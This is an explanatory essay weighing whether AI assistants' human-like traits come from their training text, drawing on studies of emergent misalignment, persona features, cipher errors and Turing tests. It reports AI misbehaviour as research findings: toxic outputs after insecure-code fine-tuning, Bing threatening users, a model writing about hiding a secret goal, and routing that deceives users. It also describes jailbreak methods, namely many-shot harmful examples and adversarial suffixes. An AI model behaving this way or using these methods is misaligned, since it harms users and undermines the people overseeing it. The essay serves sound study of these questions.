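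Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles, each a list of ten statements such as "cats are mammals". A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both, contradictions included. The articles were not labeled by author. Andreas trained a small network to predict the articles and then examined its internal state partway through each one. A simple classifier identified the type of author from that state alone with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, its output matched that type 89% of the time.

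Some arithmetic shows why training has this effect. Suppose the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, and an article opens with five statements from the first set. An author who believes only the first set was certain to open this way, an author who believes only the second couldn't have, and an author who believes both had a 1 in 32 chance. The odds are therefore 32 to 1 that the author believes only the first set, and the next statement will come from that set with probability 65/66. A network that ignored the author would give each set a probability of 1/2, so its average surprisal about which set comes next would be 1 bit, compared with about 0.11 bits for a network that inferred the author's beliefs from the opening. Pre-training adjusts the parameters to reduce surprisal, so it pushes the network to keep track of authors even though nobody made that an explicit goal.

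Something similar happens with real text. Radford and colleagues (2017), whose experiment Andreas describes, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. They found a single unit whose activity tracked whether a reviewer was pleased, and they could use it to sort film reviews into positive and negative with 92% accuracy. They could also make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by holding this unit at one extreme or the other.

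Nobody would call that network human-like, and Andreas is cautious about calling even the larger models of 2022 human-like. One of them wrote that a narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then added that she always used to make it. Andreas attributes beliefs and goals to such models only in the sense that a robot's planning software has them. But the argument applies to emotions as well as beliefs. Andreas notes that emotions also affect what people write, so tracking an author's mood should help a model predict the text, just as tracking the author's opinions does.

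### From many authors to one Assistant

A model that can imitate many authors isn't yet an assistant with a personality. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain this step as role-play, in which a model that continues a sample dialogue plays the part the dialogue sets out. They take from a 2022 online essay the idea that a model is a simulator, which can produce any number of characters but is not itself any of them.

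An actor usually studies a role beforehand, but a chatbot's role stays partly open during the conversation. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object normally hasn't settled on one, and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well. Similarly, a range of characters fits the conversation at any point, and the user's next message can change that range.

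This helps explain why, in February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and claimed to be in love with one. The love triangle is a stock plot, so a chatbot in a conversation that starts to resemble one may well go on to play the rejected lover. Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of chatbots as role-playing to counter anthropomorphism, because it reminds people how unlike a human the underlying system is. Marks and colleagues describe the system in much the same way but reach nearly the opposite practical conclusion. They think it is reasonable to anthropomorphise the Assistant, as readers do with any character in a story, provided that nobody confuses the character with the network that writes it.

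In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers created the Assistant from a description that left most of the character blank, and that models filled it in, partly from what people had written about language models. In a comment under the essay, nostalgebraist suggests that most or all of the noticeable traits of present assistants come either from an early, perhaps thoughtless, human choice or from a model's attempt to supply missing details. Frustration would be one of those supplied details. A developer who asks for a "helpful" and "harmless" character hasn't specified how it reacts to repeated failure, but the model still has to write the fifth attempt in some tone.

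Another reader of *the void* proposed an experiment that could test this. Developers would train an assistant to be consistent with everything that a real person, such as Abraham Lincoln, had written. If problems found in ordinary assistants disappeared when the character was based on that much text, thin characterisation would be a likely cause.

Marks and colleagues don't claim the general idea as their own, but their persona selection model makes it more precise by treating post-training as Bayesian updating, the process that favoured the friendly tutor over the terse reference program. Post-training leaves a distribution over characters rather than a single fixed one, so a conversation can shift it further. For example, some users get round safety training by filling a prompt with sample conversations in which the Assistant agrees to every harmful request. According to the persona selection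 model, this works because the samples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant agrees to everything.

The persona selection model allows for post-training to teach new skills as well as select a persona. One example is the exact syntax for operating Anthropic's software tools, which no character in the pre-training text could have known. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the persona accounts for all of an assistant's behaviour or whether, as some people suspect, something alien lies behind it.

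### An update with bad code

In the insecure-code experiments, the same code can be strong evidence about a character or no evidence at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a 95% probability that its character is a conscientious programmer, 4% that it is a careless one and 1% that it is a malicious one. A user asks for ordinary code, and the response in the training example contains a security hole and no warning. Suppose the conscientious programmer would do this 2% of the time, the careless one 30% and the malicious one 60%. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching rate gives 0.019, 0.012 and 0.006, which add up to 0.037. Dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of about 51%, 32% and 16%.

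| Character | At the start | After 1 example | After 2 examples | After 5 examples | After 5 examples, if the user asked for insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 95% | 51% | 5% | under 0.1% | 95% |
| Careless | 4% | 32% | 47.5% | 11% | 4% |
| Malicious | 1% | 16% | 47.5% | 89% | 1% |

Carelessness explains one or two security holes reasonably well, but malice explains five better. The last column shows the case where all three programmers would be equally willing to write insecure code for somebody who asked for it, perhaps to teach a class on security. The examples then favour none of them, so the weights don't change.

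Real training sets contain far more than five examples, so this calculation, taken literally, implies that the malicious programmer should end up with virtually all the weight. But the retrained models express malice only some of the time. One fix is to add a fourth character who writes insecure code but is otherwise pleasant. This character predicts the training examples exactly as well as the malicious one does, so their relative weight stays where pre-training left it, however many examples there are.

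Human text determines that relative weight. In what people write, someone who secretly plants security holes is rarely pleasant in every other way, so the pleasant saboteur starts with little weight. If the account is right, a model whose pre-training text contained more pleasant saboteurs should be less malicious after the same later training.

### What happened when researchers retrained models

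Betley and colleagues ran the experiment on real models in 2025. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they took assistants that already had safety training and trained them further on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security vulnerabilities. The assistants then behaved in toxic and otherwise harmful ways when people asked them general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because harmful behaviour emerges well outside the narrow training task. Training on secure code didn't produce it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational.

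The educational version is the important comparison because it corresponds to the last column of the table. That comparison makes it hard to argue that models learn to behave badly from the code alone.

A more mundane explanation is that the extra training weakens a model's safety training. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* similarly describes narrow training as something that "erodes" safety alignment. The educational comparison is some evidence against this, but it is not decisive, because only the unrequested security holes conflict with what safety training taught, and perhaps safety training weakens only when new training conflicts with it.

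Other experiments are harder to explain as a loss of safety training. The model that learned archaic bird names went on to say that the United States had 38 states, but its safety training had not covered the number of states. In another experiment by the same researchers, which Marks and colleagues also describe, a model learned to respond like the good Terminator, the protective robot in *Terminator 2*. When the researchers told it that the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, it behaved like the evil Terminator of that film. Training a model to act like the good robot would hardly teach it to act like the evil one, so it must have drawn on what it already knew about the films.

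Describing a character can also change how a model plays it. Marks and colleagues report that Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of an assistant doing so. This result makes more sense if a model plays a character using whatever it has learned about that character, from any source, than if training only strengthens or weakens particular responses.

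### Characters inside the network

These experiments show only behaviour, so they can't establish that a retrained model is reusing characters from its pre-training text. To look for those characters inside the model, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They interpret a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. They can also turn the feature up or down while the model is writing, which is called steering, and see what changes.

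In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues used this method to compare models before and after training on narrow sets of bad answers. They found emergent misalignment in many settings besides insecure code, and in each case the training activated features corresponding to misaligned characters. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was especially effective at controlling the behaviour. Turning it up made a model more misaligned, and turning it down made it less so. Marks and colleagues point out that the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents.

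A small amount of further training on harmless data could also undo the misalignment, even if the data had nothing to do with good behaviour. This is another reason to doubt that the harmful training destroyed the earlier safety training. A model would be unlikely to relearn so much from a few unrelated examples, but it might well return to a character it could still play.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features. In four models with public parameters, they found that misalignment training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters people use to get around safety training, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. By steering single features, they made well-behaved models give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time, and returned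 misaligned models almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents from an open pre-training collection for text connected with these features, and found many stories about villains and domination.

That is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that a feature active on villain stories came from them. A model might, for example, form a general concept of malice from news reports and court records and apply it to villains too. To settle the question, researchers would have to change the pre-training text.

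Good evidence about villains also doesn't show where the ordinary, helpful Assistant comes from, and that is the character people find astonishingly human-like. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in the network's activity that runs from the usual Assistant at one end to very different characters at the other. A direction is a fixed pattern of activity that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. Users can push a model away from the Assistant end on purpose, and some natural conversations do so by accident. Marks and colleagues cite emotional conversations as an example, and add that steering in this direction can make a model seem to forget that it is an AI.

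The same axis already exists in the base models, a finding that Marks and colleagues also cite. There it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. In the finished models, the Assistant lies close to helpful, professional kinds of people.

This partly explains why assistants don't talk like a fictional spaceship's computer. A model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, but it also learns that the Assistant helps with covering letters and tax questions. This is everyday work for careers advisers and accountants, but rare for robots in films. The robots still have some influence. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found in an earlier experiment that features connected with chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa, and with computer-controlled characters in video games, were often active while a model talked to users.

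Chen and colleagues (2025), whose results Marks and colleagues summarise, found similar directions for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Prompt instructions, prompt examples and further training could all move a model along these directions. The persona selection model predicts this overlap because it treats prompts and training examples as evidence about the same character. Chen and colleagues also broke down the direction for evil into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, each of which was active on pre-training text of that kind.

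There is some direct evidence about emotion too. Marks and colleagues cite a "panic" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that was active when the model was threatened with shutdown, and also on stories about people panicking. An "inner conflict" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active when the model faced an ethical dilemma, and also on stories about characters who faced one. Shared activity doesn't prove that a feature causes what the model writes, so the steering results are more persuasive. When Templeton and colleagues amplified features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm, the Assistant displayed those traits. The same features were active on text in which people displayed them. If frustration works the same way, Claude draws on what it learned from text about people sighing when it writes a sigh of its own.

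### Changing what the model reads

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on text with different amounts of writing about AI systems that behave well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models misbehave noticeably more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

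This experiment is the best evidence that pre-training text causes traits in the finished assistant, because the researchers controlled the text. But it tested good and bad behaviour, not frustration or talk of "our ancestors". To run an equivalent experiment on frustration, researchers would have to remove the passages in which people lose patience, which might leave little human writing to train on.

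The documents that Tice and colleagues added were about AI, so the experiment also shows that the characters a model draws on need not be human. In another example, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the opening of its private reasoning themselves, with a sentence about taking care not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips" and wrote that it shouldn't mention them. It is very hard to believe that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips, but an AI that wants to fill the world with them is a stock figure in writing about the dangers of AI.

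The argument from text therefore implies that assistants will resemble the characters in their training text, some of whom aren't human. Most are, especially the helpful ones, so assistants should mostly resemble people. But the same mechanism that makes an assistant sound like a tired programmer can also make it sound like a fictional robot with a secret plan.

### What the argument adds to selection for usefulness

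Human text gives a reason to expect the sigh, while the critic's three facts don't. It also explains why human traits should come as a set. The same kind of author might well produce both insecure code and talk of world domination, whereas customers who want help with their programs have no use for a connection between the two.

The argument also explains harmful traits better. Gemini's panic in *Pokémon* seems to have made the model play worse, which would be hard to explain if selection for usefulness were the main cause of human-like behaviour. A model that learned from human text would have learned that people in trouble often panic and then do something foolish, and it would need further training to stop writing that way.

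Such training may have side effects. Marks and colleagues consider a developer who trains a generally warm assistant to deny having emotions. Most of us would suspect a warm person who did this of hiding something, and the model might likewise infer that the Assistant is hiding something. The model could then become less honest in other ways. Such an assistant would still be human-like, which may be what Anthropic meant when it claimed that it wouldn't know how to train one that wasn't. However, the loss of honesty is only a prediction from the theory, and Marks and colleagues don't report an experiment on it.

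A theory that can appeal to any character in human writing risks explaining everything. Its supporters could attribute an assistant's rudeness to the rude people it learned from, or unusual politeness to polite characters in fiction. Marks and colleagues admit that it is often hard to decide whether a given behaviour supports their model. The retraining experiments are better evidence than the anecdotes because the training examples come first, so anyone can ask what sort of person would have written them before looking at how the model behaves elsewhere. However, this doesn't establish whether people did predict the results in advance.

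The theory also needs the Assistant to be a reasonably consistent character, because a loose collection of characters gives much less reason to expect human traits to appear together. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist has the impression, which is not based on measurement, that assistants' personas are becoming less coherent even as the models become more capable. The persona selection model can accommodate this, because a distribution over characters can be wide, but if the trend is real, it will become less useful for predicting what an assistant does next.

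Marks and colleagues themselves point out a further weakness in the evidence from inside the networks. Post-training creates some representations that the base model didn't have. If these are harder to interpret than the ones kept from pre-training, researchers will mostly find the old ones, however many new ones there are. Marks and colleagues call this a form of the streetlight effect, in which people search where it is easiest to look. For example, researchers can easily recognise and name a feature that is active on stories about panicking people, but they may never name one that is active only at some stage of a long programming task and corresponds to nothing anyone has written about.

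## The case that the likeness is shallow

A model might predict people very well without becoming much like them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill us all. They accept that assistants can sound angry, kind or hurt, but they think we can learn very little from this about the machine producing the words, which they expect to be not very human-like at all. If they are right, there is little real likeness to be surprised by.

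### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will do. She has to learn them as individuals because a stereotype of a drunk wouldn't be much help. A language model likewise predicts particular words from everything that came before them. The actress may become very good at slurring like Carol, one of the drunks, but nobody would expect studying them to make her drunk, and she wouldn't feel drunk if somebody asked her to act out her predictions.

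Suppose somebody keeps adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, as training adjusts a network's parameters. An adjustment that really made her drunk would also make her thinking sloppy. She might mix up what Alice would say with what Carol would say, so the person adjusting her brain would learn to avoid that kind of adjustment. Training would therefore work against making the predictor drunk, even if she had to predict many drunk people.

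Anger is a harder case, because people predict anger partly by feeling a little of it themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only because people share the same basic brain structure, so each person can use their own brain as a template for someone else's. A network doesn't start out with that structure, and they expect it to learn another way to predict what an angry person will write.

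The argument relies heavily on the example of drunkenness, which makes predictions worse, whereas many human traits would make them better. If the bar were a chess club, the actress would have to become good at chess to predict the strong players' moves, and if she beat them, nobody would say she was only pretending to be good at chess. Similarly, a model needs to grasp what other people want in order to predict David's vague answer to Linda. So the argument gives some reason to doubt that a model is frustrated inside, but much less reason to doubt that it has learned human concepts and ways of reasoning.

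The actress also had a life before she walked into the bar, and she goes back to it at closing time. But a network begins pre-training with random parameters, so whatever lies behind its characters came from the same training as they did. It could still be very strange, but we can't assume there is a performer with a separate personality.

For some purposes, it hardly matters whether an actor playing a drunk character is really drunk. If she stays in character while driving people home, they are in danger either way. Similarly, Gemini's agent seems to have played *Pokémon* worse when it wrote as if it were panicking, whether or not anything inside the network could properly be called panic.

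### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gave a more general reason to expect models to think differently from us. The web probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, with lines such as "8,633, 89, 97". The person who wrote that line only had to multiply two primes, but a model predicting what comes after 8,633 has to factor it, which is harder and, for large enough primes, hopeless. Likewise, a model predicting the text of a scientific paper has to guess results that the scientists already had when they wrote it.

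A person can misspell a word without trying, but a model that predicts the misspelling has to infer which mistake this writer will make at this point. A model that can do this needn't be prone to the mistake itself. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human, so it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the post shows only that the training task is prediction, while its title makes a claim about what the trained models are. The commenter also asked why difficulty mattered, since a conclusion that models think differently would seem to depend on the task being different, not harder. Both objections seem fair. A task can reward abilities far beyond ours, but we can't infer from this how a particular network, which performs the task imperfectly,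 does it.

The difference between making human mistakes and predicting them can also be invisible in a model's output. A language model usually writes by sampling from its own probabilities, so a base model that gives some spelling mistake a 5% chance will make that mistake about 5% of the time. Nobody could tell from the text whether it came from a careless speller or an excellent predictor of careless spellers. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore about internal processing, and the model's behaviour could still be entirely human-like. Showing that behaviour differs too requires examples.

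### Mistakes that people don't make

The best-known mistakes by AI assistants are weaker evidence of a shallow likeness than they look. Assistants can say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, but children learning decimals often make the same mistake because 11 is larger than 9, and version 9.11 of a program does come after version 9.9. The mistake is odd mainly because the same system can do advanced mathematics. Assistants can also miscount the Rs in "strawberry" because the network receives tokens, which are chunks of text, rather than letters, so it has to have learned the spelling as a separate fact.

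In a stranger case, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. Claude confirmed in its private reasoning that it did, but began its answer by calling the sum incorrect. In the next line it called the sum correct and apologised for the confusion. They also cite Nasr and colleagues (2023), who asked an assistant to repeat a word such as "company" many times. It eventually began producing text that resembled its pre-training data. A bored person might stop or complain, but wouldn't start producing bits of web pages.

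Some strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests. Zou and colleagues (2023), whose work Marks and colleagues describe, used the parameters of models that anyone can download to search for text that would make the reply likely to open with something like "Sure, here's". One result is a jumble of brackets and phrases about tutorials and grammar. People give in to flattery, threats and bribes, but it is hard to imagine a person giving in to a string like this.

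Collections of odd failures, like collections of human-like episodes, are skewed because people share the striking ones. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) were more systematic in *Embers of autoregression*. They asked what mistakes a system should make if it is trained on autoregression, which means predicting the next word from the words before it, and then looked for those mistakes.

One of their tests used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "bread" becomes "euhdg". Decoding is mechanical, so it shouldn't matter how likely anyone is to write the hidden message. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sentence and only 13% when it was a low-probability one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. GPT-4 also did better with a shift of 13 than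 with a shift of 12, which is just as simple but over a hundred times rarer in internet text.

A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests how this could happen. Suppose a model's decoding favours the correct but unusual word over a common one by 10 to 1, while ordinary text favours the common word by 50 to 1. If the model combines the two, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong word.

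People make mistakes of this kind too, as when a proofreader sees the word that ought to be there, but someone who can count back 13 letters can usually count back 12. McCoy and colleagues compare the models' trouble to human back pain, which some biologists attribute partly to walking upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs. They conclude that we shouldn't evaluate language models as if they were humans, because tests designed for people tend to show what models share with people and miss how they differ. This matters to the dispute because most of us meet assistants in conversation, which is about as human-centred as a test can be.

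GPT-4 is now an old model, and McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks were harder for such models, not impossible. Later that year they repeated some of the tests on a preview of OpenAI's o1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that the model did much better overall, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning before giving an improbable answer. The gap between common and rare versions of a task mostly closed, but reappeared on harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

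Two papers from 2025 found similar trouble. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly but kept questioning its answer because the result "does not make sense in English". A person might well have had the same doubt. But when R1 had to encode a text with a shift of 3, it got the intermediate steps right and then gave the wrong final answer, which is less human. *CipherBank* tested several models on a range of ciphers and found that none did well on all of them. On two of the ciphers, every model made many mistakes with names. Names are hard to guess from the rest of a message, so this fits what McCoy and colleagues found, although it doesn't directly test their explanation.

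The models of 2026 are far more capable, so these accuracies are out of date. The pattern of mistakes may last longer. Mistakes became much rarer between GPT-4 and o1, but they still clustered where one would expect a text predictor to make them.

### Blaming the author

Persona theorists have a reply to these arguments. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, or may be unable to write the character any better, perhaps because the author believes it too. Or the number may have nothing to do with the character, because the author is using digits to send readers a coded message. Marks and colleagues argue that only the coded message would count against their theory, since in the other two cases the author is still trying to portray a person.

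They think a model that miscounts the Rs in "strawberry" is like the author who is wrong about boiling water. Ignorance can't explain why a model denied that 3 + 5 = 8, because its reasoning contained the right answer. They suggest that the model had conflicting ideas about the Assistant. It expected the Assistant to be knowledgeable, but also to say "No" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. An actor given inconsistent stage directions might perform just as oddly. They compare the gibberish strings to getting the author drunk, whereas the actress was supposed to stay sober.

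Each of these explanations is plausible, but together ignorance, mixed directions and intoxication could explain away almost any unhuman behaviour. If human-like behaviour supports the theory and unhuman behaviour only shows the author's limits, it isn't clear what an assistant could do that would count against the theory. The coded message would count against it, but most readers would never notice a good one.

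Ignorance is easier to test than the other explanations for these mistakes. If a model can spell out "strawberry", number each R correctly, and then say in the next sentence that there are two, ignorance of the spelling doesn't explain the mistake. If unhuman mistakes come from limited ability more generally, they should become rarer as models improve. They do seem to be getting rarer, but Yudkowsky and Soares would expect that too, since a better predictor of any kind makes fewer mistakes.

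The kind of mistakes that remain is therefore more informative than how many there are. If a network were getting better at portraying a human-like character, we might expect its remaining mistakes to look more like a person's, and o1's cipher mistakes didn't. Marks and colleagues can accept this, because they think the network producing the character is a text predictor, and they claim that the Assistant's intentions are human-like, not how it carries them out. But accepting it means conceding that someone who understood the Assistant's character perfectly would still be unable to predict much of what an assistant gets wrong.

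### What might lie behind the character

A well-known cartoon shows a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, holding up a friendly mask. The cartoon illustrates the view that the network has its own goals, which may make no sense to us, and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. On this view, it could stop playing the Assistant in some extreme situation. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the outward behaviour as a mask with something unknown behind it.

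At the other end of the range, Marks and colleagues describe the network as something like an operating system running a simulation, with the Assistant as a person inside it. In this view, the simulation has no aims of its own, just as the laws of physics have none. Post-training can alter the simulation a little, for example by adding a filter that removes sexual content, but only the characters pursue goals.

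The router, a fairly simple mechanism that chooses which character to play, falls between the two. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob really doesn't know the answer, so the system deceives its users even though neither character lies. A user who reasoned about the assistant as a person would miss this.

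Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is closest to the truth. Trained models usually show no coherent goals outside the chat format, which they count as evidence against the more extreme shoggoth views. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem as part of a notebook file. But they also describe an experiment in which the Assistant's preferences appeared when the Assistant wasn't speaking.

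Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who promised to flip a coin. On heads, the model would have to work out the chance of rolling a 7 with two dice, one of its favourite kinds of task. On tails, it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of its least favourite. The message stopped at "it came up", and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%.

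To check that this wasn't just a liking for the word "heads", the researchers paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and tested every pair twice, swapping which task heads led to, for fifty versions in all. The model consistently favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred. The base model Anthropic had made it from typically gave each result about 50%.

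The trained model's answer is a very poor forecast of a fair coin. Counting only the continuations "heads" and "tails", its average surprisal would be about 3.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fifty-fifty forecast. So the trained model isn't a pure predictor of text, at least here. Each of the main views can explain why. The shoggoth may have come to share the Assistant's tastes, those tastes may have spread to everything the operating system runs, or the model may have learned to tell stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like.

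However, this result doesn't fit the comparison with the actress well, because she was supposed to keep her own mind separate from the parts she played. The network was indifferent to the coin until it learned to play a character with strong preferences, and afterwards those preferences affected text that wasn't part of the role. This suggests that learning to play a character can change the network itself, though the result covers only one kind of preference in one model and doesn't show that the model feels anything about poisoned water.

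### The observer's share

People may also read some of the likeness into AI assistants. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple rules and in its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. If a user mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about their family. People nevertheless credited it with human qualities, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect.

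Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, compared ELIZA with modern models. In their version of Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The judges in the 1,023 games were university students and paid participants recruited online. The researchers instructed all the language models to convince the judge that they were human. In some games, the instructions also told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. If judges could not tell a machine from a person, they would pick the machine as the person in half its games.

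| Machine | Games won, with the character | Games won, without it | Games won in a 15-minute version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA | does not apply | 23% | 17% |

All the language models in the 15-minute version were given the character to play. GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the real people it competed against when it played the character, but without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges.

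Some of the judges who took ELIZA for a human may have been gullible, but many picked it because it didn't behave like the AI they expected. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person, or fails to fit the judge's idea of a machine, which is how a machine can seem more human than real people do.

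The judges' methods support this reading. They made small talk in 61% of games and most often mentioned style, such as a typo, when explaining their verdicts. As with the gibberish strings, the difference was easier to see in unusual exchanges. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, although few tried this and those who did may have been better judges.

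The results also complicate Anthropic's claim that human-like behaviour is the default. Bergen suggests, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so. They needed instructions to be shy and use slang. However, Anthropic's claim was about an assistant's apparent psychology, and an assistant can express frustration in writing that nobody would mistake for a person's.

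The ELIZA effect is a good reason to discount the impression a chatbot leaves after a pleasant conversation. It is a much weaker reason to discount the results of the retraining experiments, which don't depend on anyone reading feelings into a model.

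## Whether training for usefulness adds human traits or removes them

The most direct way to test the selection argument against the argument from text is to compare a base model with the assistant developers make from it. Both learned from human writing, but only the assistant was also rewarded for helpfulness in training. If those rewards make assistants human-like, the assistant should resemble people more than its base model does. If human text is responsible, the base model should already be human-like, and post-training might preserve or reduce that resemblance.

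The comparison tests only the causal version of the selection argument, that rewarding useful replies produces the human traits. It doesn't address the LessWrong critic's original point about which systems people keep.

### Predicting what people choose

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. They assembled it after asking other researchers to contribute data. In one experiment, people saw compound words and pressed E if the word existed in English and R if it didn't. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" and accepted "bloodshed", but also rejected "seaplane". A model that predicts people well has to allow for mistakes like this.

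For each response a participant makes, the model receives the instructions and everything the participant did before it, then assigns the response a probability p. Its score is −log p, so a lower score means a better prediction. A model that samples from its own probabilities will press the wrong key about as often as it predicts people will, so the score is a reasonable measure of how closely its outward behaviour, including mistakes, resembles theirs.

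Binz and colleagues tested three families of models that anyone can download: Qwen, Llama and Olmo. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version did. They express the size of the difference as Cohen's d:

d = (average score after post-training − average score before) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. They calculated d for each experiment and averaged the results. It came to 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason in steps, and 0.07 for models trained to handle images.

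These effects are small, since psychologists conventionally call even a d of 0.2 small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the post-trained model was worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Post-training therefore does little to make a human-like system less so, but under the causal version of the selection argument, it should have made the system more human-like.

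The gap also widened in newer instruction-tuned Qwen models, where d was 0.02 in version 2, 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in version 3 and 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. One model family is weak evidence for a general trend. Marks and colleagues wrote that they had not noticed their persona account becoming a worse guide to assistants during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. Both observations could be right, since an assistant's character might stay recognisable while its choices in laboratory tasks became less like ours.

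Overconfidence alone doesn't seem to explain why post-trained models score worse. It can worsen a model's score even when the model correctly identifies the likelier answer. Suppose 70% of people press E. Using natural logarithms, a model that gives E a probability of 70% will have an average score of 0.61, while one that gives it 95% will have a worse score of 0.93. To check whether overconfidence was the cause, Binz and colleagues counted how often each model's most probable answer matched the participant's. Overconfidence alone shouldn't reduce that number, but the post-trained models did worse on it too.

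### One person and a crowd

A model can get worse at predicting people in general without becoming less like a person. Someone who never gambles is as human as anyone else, but if we used her habits to predict other participants' choices, we would do badly on those who gamble. The persona selection model leads us to expect a similar result from post-training, because post-training narrows the many characters a model can play to roughly one.

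Research on writing shows how an average can mislead here. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes work by Zamaraeva and colleagues, who found that human authors differed from one another more than any of them differed from a language model. The model wrote like an average author, which put it fairly close to everyone. Similarly, a base model might score better than the assistant on Psych-201 because it can imitate anyone, while the assistant has taken on one particular character.

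This reply is good but incomplete. The gap was largest in reasoning tasks and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up the shortcuts and biases in human reasoning, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. An assistant may have a definite character and still have lost biases that most people share.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the Assistant as users meet it. Binz and colleagues presented the transcripts as plain text because every kind of model predicted people better in that format. In the chat format, the instruction-tuned models predicted people even less accurately. None of the models was Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, whose developers don't release the base versions. Pressing E or R also gives little opportunity to show warmth, embarrassment or frustration.

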